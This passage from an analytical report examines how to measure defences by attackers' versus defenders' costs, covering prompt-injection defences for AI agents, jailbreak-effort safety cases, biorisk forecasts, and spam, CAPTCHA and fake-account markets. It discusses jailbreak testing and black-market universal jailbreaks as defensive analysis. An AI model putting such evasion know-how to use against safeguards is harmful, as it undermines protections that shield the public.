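An error in the defender's cost changes the ratio more when that cost is small. A check that adds 10 cents to the cost of an attack and costs the defender 0.2 cents has a ratio of 50. If the estimate of the defender's cost could be off by 0.1 cents either way, the ratio could be anywhere from 33 to 100. If the check cost the defender 10.2 cents instead, the same error would put the ratio between 0.97 and 0.99.

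At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run the honeypot for the example session would cost about a two-hundredth of a cent. An analyst paid $36 an hour costs one cent per second. If an analyst spent one second reading the log, counting that time would therefore lower a ratio based on electricity alone by a factor of about 200.

The problem becomes extreme if an evaluator counts only the tokens that a defence adds. Spotlighting, which marks outside material as data so that the agent won't treat it as instructions, reduced the attack success rate by 10.6 percentage points in the telecom test. To two decimal places, the agent used 1.63 million tokens both with and without spotlighting. Dividing the reduction by the extra tokens therefore means dividing by zero, or by a tiny number that depends on rounding and chance.

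Averaging ratios can make these errors worse. Suppose the attacker loses $10 in each of two sessions, while the defender spends $1 in the first and $100 in the second. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average about 5, so the attacker appears to be losing heavily. But the attacker lost $20 in total and the defender spent $101, an overall ratio of about 0.2. The DER avoids this mistake because it adds up the costs before dividing.

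### Measures that affect each other

A ratio measured for one defence may not hold when others are present. Analysts often compared parts of a defence system by their cost per enemy "kill". In *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957), Walsh, of the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation, found that this can work if the parts don't affect one another. His simplified mathematical model of an attack on a whole defence system indicated that the comparison is often misleading when the parts interact. For example, a radar shoots down nothing, so its cost per kill is infinite, but the guns may miss most of their targets without it.

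Measures can also duplicate each other. Suppose a company has $200 and can choose between three filters that cost $100 each. In separate tests against the same 100 attacks, filter A stops 60, filter B stops 55 and filter C stops 30. The company buys A and B because they stop the most attacks per dollar. But both detect suspicious wording, and B stops only 5 of the 40 attacks that get past A. Filter C detects unusual account activity and would have stopped 25 of those 40. A and B together stop 65 attacks, while A and C would have stopped 85.

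Du and colleagues tested two defences together, RATION and Meta SecAlign. Meta SecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model with extra training to resist injected instructions. In one test, RATION reduced the attack success rate on the ordinary model from 25.3% to 3.4%, a fall of 21.9 percentage points. On Meta SecAlign, it reduced the rate from 1.9% to 0.5%, a fall of only 1.4 points. If RATION costs the same to run in both cases, each dollar spent on it prevents about 16 times as many successful attacks on the ordinary model as on Meta SecAlign.

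The second layer may still be worth adding. It removed about three-quarters of the successful attacks that remained, which could matter a lot if each one does a lot of damage. But a developer who already uses Meta SecAlign shouldn't expect the return that the first test suggests.

### No all-purpose criterion

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, called the choice of what to compare "the criterion problem". Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, whose example about sinking enemy ships appeared earlier, wrote in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) that "there is no all-purpose criterion". The right test depends on which alternatives the decision-maker has, what they must take as given, and what they can measure.

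Watts (2017) argues in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* that Germany wasn't close to cutting the supply line across the Atlantic in November 1942, even though that month's exchange ratio looked disastrous for the Allies. German submarines sank nearly 730,000 tons of shipping and Germany lost 13 submarines, or about 56,000 tons for each submarine lost. The Allies feared that a shortage of ships would delay the invasion of Europe. But the ratio doesn't account for how many ships still arrived or how quickly American shipyards could replace the ones that sank.

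An operation can also succeed despite a poor ratio. During the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, aircraft carried more than 1.5 million tons of coal into a city that the Soviet Union had blockaded. The cost per ton would have been far higher than by rail. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness*, published in 1963, argues that the airlift was nevertheless excellent value, because it contributed to a major Western success in the Cold War. But an analyst can justify almost any expense by choosing a grand enough output afterward, so the analyst has to choose the output beforehand, and it has to be the one the decision-maker cares about.

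Hitch and McKean's approach makes the choice easier by fixing either the cost or the benefit. Melese, Richter and Solomon write in *Military Cost-Benefit Analysis (CBA)* that the analyst looks either for the cheapest way to reach a set goal or for the most capability that a set budget can buy. Ammons and Roenigk make the same point about the method in general in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. If all the options cost the same, the analyst can concentrate on their benefits, and if they have the same benefits, only the costs need comparing. The analyst doesn't need to divide one by the other in either case.

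### When ranking by ratio is sound

Ranking by ratio is useful when a defender has a fixed budget to divide among many measures, provided the outputs are comparable and the measures don't affect each other. Suppose a company has $1,000 for decoys, which cost $100 each. On average, a decoy of type A wastes 50 hours of a skilled attacker's time, type B wastes 30 and type C wastes 20. The company has six places where type A would work and plenty for the others. If it buys the decoys with the best ratio first, it gets six of type A and four of type B, which waste 420 hours in total. Replacing any of these with one that wastes less time would lower the total.

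If B's 30 hours came from automated scripts instead of skilled people, the outputs would no longer be comparable, and the company would have to decide how many script hours count as one human hour. If attackers who found one decoy became better at spotting the rest, the measures would no longer be independent, and the tenth decoy would waste less of their time than the first.

Buying the measures with the best ratios first also works reliably only if each measure is small compared with the budget or can be bought in part. Suppose a defender has $100. Measure A costs $60 and adds $180 to attackers' costs, a ratio of 3. Measures B and C cost $50 each and add $125 and $120, for ratios of 2.5 and 2.4. A defender who buys A first can't afford B or C, but buying B and C instead would add $245.

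Economists use a related rule for large budgets. Melese and colleagues explain that, under certain conditions, a budget does the most good when the last dollar spent on each item contributes equally to the goal. The Pentagon analysts of 1964 divided their money this way among shelters, interceptors and other defences. The rule fails for the five network entrances because the first four checks contribute nothing until the fifth is in place.

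If the budget isn't fixed, a ranking can't replace the decision about how much protection to buy. *A Theory of Cost-Effectiveness for Military Systems Analysis* (Fox, 1965) argues that analysts should give the decision-maker a schedule of alternatives, with the cost and effectiveness of each, instead of recommending one. For the AI agents, the schedule would list Spotlighting, which lets 31.7% of attacks succeed and uses almost no extra tokens, and RATION, which lets 6.4% succeed and uses about a third more tokens. A company whose agents book restaurants might choose Spotlighting, while a bank would probably choose RATION.

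## When does a dearer attack mean less harm?

Raising the price of an attack prevents harm only if it changes what attackers do. An attacker who pays the higher price does as much damage as before. To work out how much harm a measure prevents, a defender therefore needs to know what attackers stand to gain, how much damage each would do, and whether they can try again after failing.

### The attacker's decision

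Cantelli-Forti and colleagues express the attacker's decision as a condition. In simplified notation, an attack stays attractive as long as

*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*

Here *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the target, and *V* is what the target is worth to the attacker. The factor *q*, between 0 and 1, measures how authentic and useful the attacker expects the prize to be, and *C* is the cost of the operation.

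Suppose a thief sees a 50% chance of reaching a customer database worth $10,000 and is 80% confident that the data are real (*q* = 0.8). The attack is then worth $4,000 to him before costs. If a new defence raises his costs from $1,000 to $3,000, he still attacks, because he expects to clear $1,000. He would give up if his costs rose above $4,000. He would also give up at $3,000 if decoys halved *q* to 0.4, because the attack would then be worth only $2,000.

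As with firing an interceptor, a measure must cost the defender less than the loss it prevents. That loss depends on what the target is worth to the defender, which can be very different from *V*. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues give the example of a patent that cost its owner $1 million. A competitor that already has the factories and customers may value the patent far more, and may be willing to spend more to steal it than the owner would think reasonable to spend protecting it. The researchers conclude that defenders can't use deception to outspend an attacker who puts an almost unlimited value on success, although they can still use it to delay that attacker and gather intelligence. Imposing modest costs on attackers works better against opportunists.

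### A hundred attackers

In an invented population, 60 pranksters value a successful attack at $200, 30 thieves value it at $5,000, and 10 spies value it at $1 million. An attack costs $100 and always works, so all of them attack. Each prankster causes $1,000 of harm, each thief $10,000 and each spy $1 million, for a total of $10.36 million.

The defender can buy measure A and then add either B or C. The ratio in the table is the rise in the cost of one attack divided by the price of the measure just added.

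| Measures in place | Price of the measure just added | Cost of an attack | Ratio (attacker ÷ defender) | Attackers it deters | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 | – | – | – |
| A | $10,000 | $1,000 | 0.09 | 60 pranksters | $60,000 |
| A and B | $18,000 | $5,500 | 0.25 | 30 thieves | $300,000 |
| A and C | $3,000 | $4,000 | 1.0 | None | $0 |

Measure C has by far the best ratio but prevents no harm, because $4,000 deters only pranksters, who had already given up, and not thieves. Measures A and B have poor ratios, but both satisfy the defender's condition. A prevents harm worth six times its cost, and B almost 17 times.

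A is worth buying, but it prevents only 0.6% of the total harm, because nearly all the harm comes from the spies, who would pay up to $1 million. The defender could still truthfully report that attacks now cost ten times as much and that 60% of attackers have given up.

Using the attackers' total spending makes the comparison worse. With A in place, the 40 remaining attackers spend a total of $40,000. Adding C raises that to $160,000, or $40 for each dollar the defender pays. Adding B raises it to only $55,000, or 83 cents per dollar, because the thieves stop spending. A measure that deterred everyone would cut attackers' spending to zero, so a defender who judged it by that spending would think it had failed.

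Price has a more direct effect on attackers with a fixed budget. A criminal with $1,000 can make ten attacks at $100 each but only five at $200, so doubling the price halves the harm even though every attack is still profitable. The effect may not last, since the criminal can spend the proceeds of the first five attacks on more.

### The same price, with and without retries

Most defences also block some attacks. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which models how attack and defence strategies spread through a population, rearranges the attacker's condition to show how reliable the blocking has to be. If an attack costs *c* and a success is worth *b*, attacking stops paying once the chance of being blocked exceeds

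1 − *c*/*b*

At $100 per attack, a filter would have to block more than 50% of attacks to deter the pranksters, 98% to deter the thieves and 99.99% to deter the spies. At $4,000 per attack, blocking 20% is enough to deter the thieves. Measure C could be a good purchase for a defender who already has A and a filter that blocks 25% of attacks, because a thief's expected gain from an attempt would be $3,750, which justifies spending $1,000 but not $4,000.

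Blocking can also prevent harm without deterring anyone, but only if the attacker can't keep trying. Suppose that instead of A, B or C, the defender buys a filter that blocks 90% of attacks, and each attempt still costs $100. The average cost per success is then $1,000, the same as with measure A. If attackers can retry as often as they like, the filter also prevents the same share of the harm as A, 0.6%, because the pranksters give up but the thieves and spies continue until they succeed. If a ban limits each attacker to one attempt, the filter prevents about 90% of the harm.

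The cost per success is $1,000 in both cases, so a reader needs to know what happens after a failed attempt. For AI models, that depends on how quickly a provider notices hostile requests and how easily a banned user can open another account.

### Less harm from attacks that cost the same

Defenders can also reduce the value of a successful attack. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who can invest in finding vulnerabilities before an attacker does and in repairing the system after a break-in. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits to a plan first, here the defender. The attacker sees that plan and then decides how much effort to spend searching for a way in.

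The attacker gives up when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* ÷ *c*

On the left, *m* is the rate at which the defender finds vulnerabilities and *μ* is the rate at which it repairs break-ins. On the right, *v* is the attacker's gain for each unit of time inside the system, *r* is how productive the search is, and *c* is the cost of a unit of search effort. Raising *c* helps the defender. Faster repair also helps, because halving the length of a break-in halves its value to the attacker.

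Majumdar and Chavan calculated what happens when attacks are very cheap. If the defender could invest only in discovery, the expected compromise time was 0.79 units. If it could invest in both, it put all its extra money into repair, and the expected time fell to 0.30. The defender's total cost, including expected losses, fell from 6.57 to 4.10. The model's formulas also give the attacker's spending and the results with no extra defence:

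| Extra investment | Defender's extra spending | Chance of a break-in | Expected compromise time | Attacker's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Discovery | 0.23 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Repair | 1.68 | 73% | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Faster repair leaves the attacker less to gain, so the attacker searches less. But a given amount of search effort is as likely to succeed as it would be with no extra defence, so an evaluator who measured the cost of a break-in would find no improvement.

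Better discovery raises the attacker's spending, because the attacker searches harder to find the vulnerability first, while better repair lowers it. Dividing the change in the attacker's spending by the defender's gives a ratio of about 0.33 for discovery and about −0.15 for repair. Yet repair cuts the expected compromise time by 63%, while discovery cuts it by 4%.

A higher attack price reduces harm in this model, but unevenly. When the cost of search effort doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, the expected compromise time falls only from 0.30 to 0.25, even after the defender adjusts its spending. At 0.6, it is worth it for the defender to buy enough protection to deter the attacker completely. From 4 upward, the defender's existing defences are enough to do so.

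Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. The model also assumes that harm grows with the length of the break-in. This is reasonable when a hijacked account sends spam, but wrong when a thief copies a database in the first minute or when someone needs an AI model to answer only one question.

### When a defence costs more than it saves

A safety measure can make attacks less successful and still increase the total harm if it causes enough mistakes of its own. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) examines this for AI systems that classify images. An attacker can fool such a system with an adversarial example, an image altered in ways a person would hardly notice. Developers can train the system to resist these images, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary ones. In one well-known case, accuracy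 on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

The defence pays only if the share of adversarial images is greater than

Δacc ÷ (Δacc + Δrob)

where Δacc is the accuracy lost on ordinary images and Δrob is the accuracy gained on adversarial ones. In this case, the threshold was about 17%. With a Δacc of 7.9 percentage points, that implies a Δrob of roughly 39 points. If 100 of 1,000 images are adversarial, the defended system gets about 39 more of those right but about 71 more of the other 900 wrong. If 300 are adversarial, it gets about 117 more right and 55 more wrong.

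The 17% figure assumes that every mistake does the same harm, whether or not an attacker caused it. If a mistake on an adversarial image does *k* times as much harm, the threshold becomes Δacc ÷ (Δacc + *k* × Δrob), which is about 2% when *k* is 10. Samsinger and colleagues think the realistic share of adversarial inputs could be as low as 1%. At 1%, the defence reduces total harm only if a successful attack does at least 20 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That seems likely for a system that checks passports, but not for one that sorts holiday photos.

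Newer safeguards can make far fewer mistakes. If a language model's filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of honest requests and stops 90% of attacks, the equal-cost threshold is about one attack in 1,800 requests.

The price of an attack matters in this game only if it changes the attacker's decision. Attacking pays when the success rate is greater than

(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) ÷ (reward for success + penalty for failure)

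Suppose an attempt costs $1, a success earns $100, and failure carries no penalty. An attacker needs a success rate above 1% to profit on average. Doubling the cost of an attempt raises this threshold only to 2%, but keeping the cost at $1 and adding a $100 penalty for failure raises it to 50.5%. Samsinger and colleagues argue that in practice attempts are cheap and failures usually go unpunished, so a rational attacker will attack even when the chance of success is slight. A small increase in the cost of an attempt would then leave the share of adversarial images unchanged.

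### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could connect the measured effort of breaking an AI model's safeguards with the harm those safeguards prevent. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which proposes safety cases for AI misuse, takes its definition of the term from a UK Ministry of Defence standard.

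The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays skilled testers to get answers from the protected model and plots how many requests each tester fulfils against the time spent evading safeguards. Each answer scores from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their results, based on how long other testers need to get around a ban.

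The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI system adds. Its basic formula is

expected annual harm = *a* × *D* × average chance of success

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success depends on how long an attacker works on the project. Experts estimate how much time attackers are willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed in that time, both without the AI system and with an unprotected version. The safeguards enter as lost time. If an attacker could do a piece of work in *t* days with the unprotected model and needs *E* extra days to evade the safeguards, the chance of success after *t* + *E* days with the protected model equals the chance after *t* days with the unprotected one.

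Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and safeguards double the time that every step takes. A year with the protected model then gets an attacker as far as six months with the unprotected one. The chances of success might look like this:

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No AI system | Unprotected AI system | Protected AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
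| One month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 30% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| One year | 10% | 5% | 20% | 12% |

The expected annual harm is $5 million without the AI system, $41 million with the system but no safeguards, and $18 million with the system and its safeguards. The system therefore adds $36 million of expected annual harm without safeguards and $13 million with them. The developer releases it only if the added harm is below a limit set in advance.

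This method combines the testers' hours with three things a cost-exchange ratio leaves out: what attackers could do anyway, how long they would persist and how much damage they would cause. It doesn't include the total burden of the safeguards on the developer and its users, which the developer would still have to compare with the $23 million of prevented harm.

### Testing the safety case

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, which they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. They also warn that an overly cautious evaluation could burden companies with false alarms.

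Attackers' willingness to spend time is especially hard to measure. If 20% of attackers in the example would persist for a year and only 50% would stop after a month, the protected system would add $20 million of expected harm instead of $13 million, even though the testers' results would be the same.

The model also uses a fixed number of attempts, although an AI system that makes success more likely could lead more people to try. If it doubled the attempts from 10 to 20, the protected system would add $31 million. In one scenario in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan attacks, and Righetti (2025) doubles the share of people who would try in two of his three groups. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each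 one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Across nine scenarios, AI increased risk through all four factors, and none was consistently the most important. Of these factors, a tester's hours mainly provide evidence about the chance of success.

Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers would make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model is protected. A real attacker could skip the requests that are hardest to get past the safeguards and find those answers in a library or with another model. The attacker would then lose less time than the tests suggest.

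The formula can also overstate the benefit of good safeguards. Suppose the safeguards made every step take 12 times as long. A year with the protected model would equal one month with the unprotected one, so the most persistent attackers would have a 1% chance of success. They have a 5% chance with no AI system. The formula would then give an expected harm of $1 million, which implies that releasing the system prevents $4 million of harm. In reality, those attackers would stop using the system. The developer can correct this by using the chance of success without AI as a minimum.

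If each attacker's chance of success stays the same, expected harm doesn't depend on whether attempts are independent. It is the same whether ten attackers each have a separate 1% chance or share a single 1% chance of all succeeding together, though the shared chance could produce a far worse year. The more serious problem is that a shared jailbreak also raises each attacker's chance of success. If one person finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it without the hours of work the testers put in.

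Clymer and colleagues address this by having testers keep looking for new attacks after release, including on social media and black markets. The developer then has a month to fix the problem or restrict access. In a simulation with example parameters, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so the one-month deadline was short enough. The researchers accept that a month would be too long for harm that someone could cause within days.

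Their argument also covers only novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice could easily afford a universal jailbreak at the prices FAR.AI reported for the two weaker models. The example developer therefore buys jailbreaks itself if their black-market price falls to what a novice might pay. The safety case assumes that the AI system can't add significant risk by helping anyone more capable. In the population of pranksters, thieves and spies, this assumption would exclude the people who cause nearly all the harm.

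### How uncertain are the estimates of harm?

Measuring the effort an attack takes more precisely may do little to narrow the final estimate of harm. In Righetti's scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody took further precautions. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but his 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000. If a developer learned that jailbreaking took 12 hours instead of ten, that 20% change would be tiny compared with the 250-fold range.

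*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) accounts for uncertainty by asking experts for a range for each input, then drawing thousands of combinations from those ranges. This produces a distribution of possible risks, which shows the uncertainty that a single figure would hide but is no more reliable than the experts' judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which applies this approach, advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

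Another approach is to ask experts directly about the effect of safeguards. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The survey's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the experts' median estimate as 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screened customers and orders.

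These medians imply that the protections would remove about 90% of the added risk. The 0.4% estimate is for both protections together, so we can't tell from it how much of the reduction comes from the jailbreak safeguards. The experts could also be badly wrong. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

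Forecasters also expect risk to change less than attackers' abilities do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. The forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. On that estimate, a safeguard that removed the fivefold advantage would about halve the risk, rather than cut it by four-fifths.

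## What happened when defenders raised attackers' costs?

Researchers have studied defences against spam, fake accounts and car theft using real prices, sales and crime figures. One defence disrupted attackers even though their prices barely changed. In another case, the most profitable attackers would have stayed in business even if prices had risen twentyfold.

### Making senders pay for email

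In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested a way to deter spam without charging senders money. Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to spend time solving a mathematical puzzle, and the recipient's computer would check the answer. Computer scientists call this proof of work. Someone who sends a few emails a day would barely notice the delay, but a spammer would run out of computing time.

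*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. It used spammers' prices and email logs from a large British internet provider, but didn't test a working scheme.

A spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to buy, power and connect. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, sending 20,000 emails a day covered that cost. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds to solve for each email would limit the computer to about that many, so the spammer would make no profit.

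But the rate advertisers paid spammers could rise. About 0.003% of the people who received spam bought something, so advertisers were paying $1.67 per sale. If puzzles pushed the rate up to 0.1 cents per email, which spammers had charged in the past, advertisers would pay $33.33 per sale. Some companies could afford that because they sold fake medicines for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make. The puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to make sending spam unprofitable even at the higher rate.

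Spammers could also use other people's computers, and Laurie and Clayton assumed that they had taken control of a million machines with viruses. To keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day. An ordinary computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, and would need almost six hours to solve the puzzles for them. On the day that Laurie and Clayton examined, 1.56% of about 50,000 customers exceeded the daily limit. Many people switch on their computers only shortly before sending email, so they also checked the limit hour by hour and found that it would have delayed 13% of customers.

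A cost-exchange ratio could easily hide this problem. By the paper's figures, spammers sent about 47 billion emails a day, and everyone else sent about 15 billion, not counting mailing lists. If every email required the same puzzle and nobody changed their behaviour, spammers would do about three times as much computing as legitimate senders, a ratio of 3 in the defender's favour. But if the spammers used hijacked machines, their owners would pay for the computing.

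Adam Back, who invented a puzzle scheme called hashcash, objected that a system could require a puzzle only when people first write to someone new. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculations but would add many complications. The first version of the paper concluded that proof of work would not solve spam, but the revised version rejects only a simple scheme in which every email carries a puzzle.

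### The price of a solved CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test, often a picture of distorted letters, that people can pass more easily than software can. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop spammers from opening accounts automatically. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied businesses that solve CAPTCHAs for spammers, many of which pay people in low-wage countries to do it. The researchers bought solutions from eight services over about five months and signed up as workers with two. The cheapest services charged $1 per thousand solutions. Seven of the eight got 86–89% of their answers right, and the median wait across all services was 14 seconds.

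Spammers earn so little per message that even a tenth of a cent per account can matter. Motoyama and colleagues use an earlier study's estimate that spammers earn $0.00001 per message, so a spammer has to send 100 messages from a new email account to pay for its CAPTCHA. If the provider closes the account after 50 messages, the spammer loses money. If the account lasts for 10,000 messages, the spammer clears almost 10 cents. Whether the same CAPTCHA stops spammers can therefore depend on how quickly the provider closes their accounts. The researchers warn that the $0.00001 is a single estimate and comes from a different kind of spam.

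The researchers also interviewed the owner of one CAPTCHA-solving service, whom they call Mr. E. He had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of his traffic. This fits the researchers' argument that CAPTCHAs keep out attackers with inefficient businesses. But many markets have a few very large customers, and the researchers didn't compare the amount of spam on sites with and without CAPTCHAs.

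Workers' pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010. The researchers attribute this to competition and to recruitment in cheaper labour markets. A website that kept the same CAPTCHA throughout could therefore have become steadily cheaper to attack.

A harder CAPTCHA can raise attackers' costs for a while. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced one that asked users to pick out the cats from a set of cat and dog photographs. Within about five weeks, a service called DeCaptcher offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Its workers took a median of 39 seconds, compared with 17 for ordinary CAPTCHAs, and got 46.5% right. If customers had to pay for wrong answers too, a thousand correct ones cost about $8.60, roughly four times as much as for ordinary CAPTCHAs.

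CAPTCHAs also take up legitimate users' time. If a person needs ten seconds to solve one and values their time at $18 an hour, each CAPTCHA costs them 5 cents, while a spammer pays a tenth of a cent. The ratio of spammers' total costs to users' total costs reaches 1 only if there are 50 fake registrations for every real one.

To spare most users from stricter checks, Google asked for confirmation by text message only in suspicious cases, such as several registrations from the same internet address. Motoyama and colleagues report that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand, then became hard to find at any price. Their evidence is anecdotal, but it points to a problem with using prices to judge a defence, because there is no new price to record if the defence stops sellers from supplying any accounts.

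### Twitter's purge of fake accounts

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed a criminal market for fake Twitter accounts before and after Twitter acted against it. With Twitter's permission, they bought about 121,000 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. The median price was 4 cents per account, and no seller raised its price by more than 3 cents during the study.

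The researchers used patterns in the accounts' names and registration to find several million more from the same sellers. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, including those still in stock. Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 accounts from the ten sellers who seemed to have the largest stocks. They saw no appreciable rise in price and no delay in delivery, but Twitter had already suspended 90% of the accounts they received. When they asked for replacements, one seller replied, "All of the stock got suspended".

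The price per working account measures the purge's effect better than the advertised price, because it includes the cost of the failures, as Irregular's cost per success does. After the purge, accounts were still advertised at 4 cents each, but only 10% worked, so a working account cost 40 cents. That was ten times the earlier cost if all the accounts had worked before. Two weeks later, 54% of a new batch of 6,879 accounts were suspended on arrival, so a working one cost about 9 cents. These figures assume that the buyer got no replacements. Some sellers promised to replace faulty accounts within 48 hours, and a buyer who got replacements would have paid less per working account.

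Even the price per working account doesn't measure how much spam the purge prevented. In a typical month of activity, these sellers had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam. Permanently shutting down all 27 sellers would have left most spam accounts in place, and their customers could have gone to other sellers. Thomas and colleagues measured how far the market recovered in two weeks, but not whether Twitter's users saw less spam.

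The study also shows how hard it is to isolate what one check costs attackers. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, 56% more than the $30 for accounts without one. A forum offered Hotmail addresses for about $6 per thousand, so buying the addresses would explain only about a third of the $17 gap. The rest could come from the work of answering confirmation messages, or from other differences between the accounts. Nobody switched email confirmation on or off during the study, so the 56% compares different products rather than prices before and after a change.

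Counting only blocked attempts overstates how effective Twitter's CAPTCHA was. When Twitter demanded one, 92% of account sellers' registration attempts failed, but the sellers still filled 70% of the researchers' orders within a day. They could keep trying, and they registered about two-thirds of the accounts from fresh internet addresses that didn't trigger a CAPTCHA.

A phone check makes an account expensive only if the attacker has to pay for the phone number. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, describe phone-verified accounts as 10 to 100 times more expensive than others. But when they bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 more, they found that criminals often used free internet phone numbers. The full paper, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, explains that this let the criminals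 avoid the cost the check was supposed to impose.

### When is a market price good evidence?

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces a public index of what it costs to get past phone checks. The index lists the prices that vendors charge to receive a platform's confirmation code on a phone number they control. It tracks daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the article in *Science* about the index. The researchers found 17 vendors and used five whose prices and stock were freely available, according to beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*. Sellers who deal in private could therefore have very different prices.

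The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) lists average verification prices that include $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram, $0.10 for X and $0.08 for Facebook. Other users can see a person's phone number on WhatsApp and Telegram, and verification is cheaper on platforms that hide it. A scammer who pretends to be a local business may pay extra for a local number if the victim will see it. WhatsApp verification could therefore cost more than Facebook's even if WhatsApp's check is no stricter, so these prices don't rank the platforms' defences.

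Price differences between countries are easier to connect to a defence. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but only $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. Japan and Australia have high SIM-card costs and require photo ID. The ID rules probably raise the price of a local number, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of fake accounts. If a platform hides phone numbers, a buyer may be able to target Japanese users with a British number instead.

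Prices can also rise because more people want to buy. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp verifications appeared to jump in countries about to hold national elections, which suggests that influence campaigns were buying more of them. A platform that had tightened its checks in the same month might wrongly credit the increase to its own work. Sales figures could help separate the two explanations, as in this invented example:

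| Situation | Price per account | Accounts sold per day | Buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | $0.10 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| After stricter phone checks | $0.20 | 6,000 | $1,200 |
| Week before an election | $0.20 | 15,000 | $3,000 |

Stricter checks and an election both double the price, but the checks cut sales by 40% while the election increases them by half. If both happened in the same week, their effects on sales could cancel out, so an analyst would also want prices from a similar platform or country that hadn't changed its checks.

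A price rise is better evidence that a defence had an effect if it comes soon after the defence changes and sales also fall. Even then, the buyers who drop out may have caused little of the harm, like the pranksters in the earlier example, or they may find another way to attack.

A steady price is weak evidence that a defence has failed. The Twitter sellers kept their prices the same while delivering mostly useless accounts, and other sellers might accept a smaller profit to keep their customers. Mr. E said that half his revenue was profit, so a service like his could pay much more for labour without raising its prices.

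### Engine immobilisers and car theft

Economists have directly measured the harm from car theft. An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that cuts off a car's ignition, fuel system, starter or a combination of them (Potter and Thomas, *Engine Immobilisers*). The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars from 1998.

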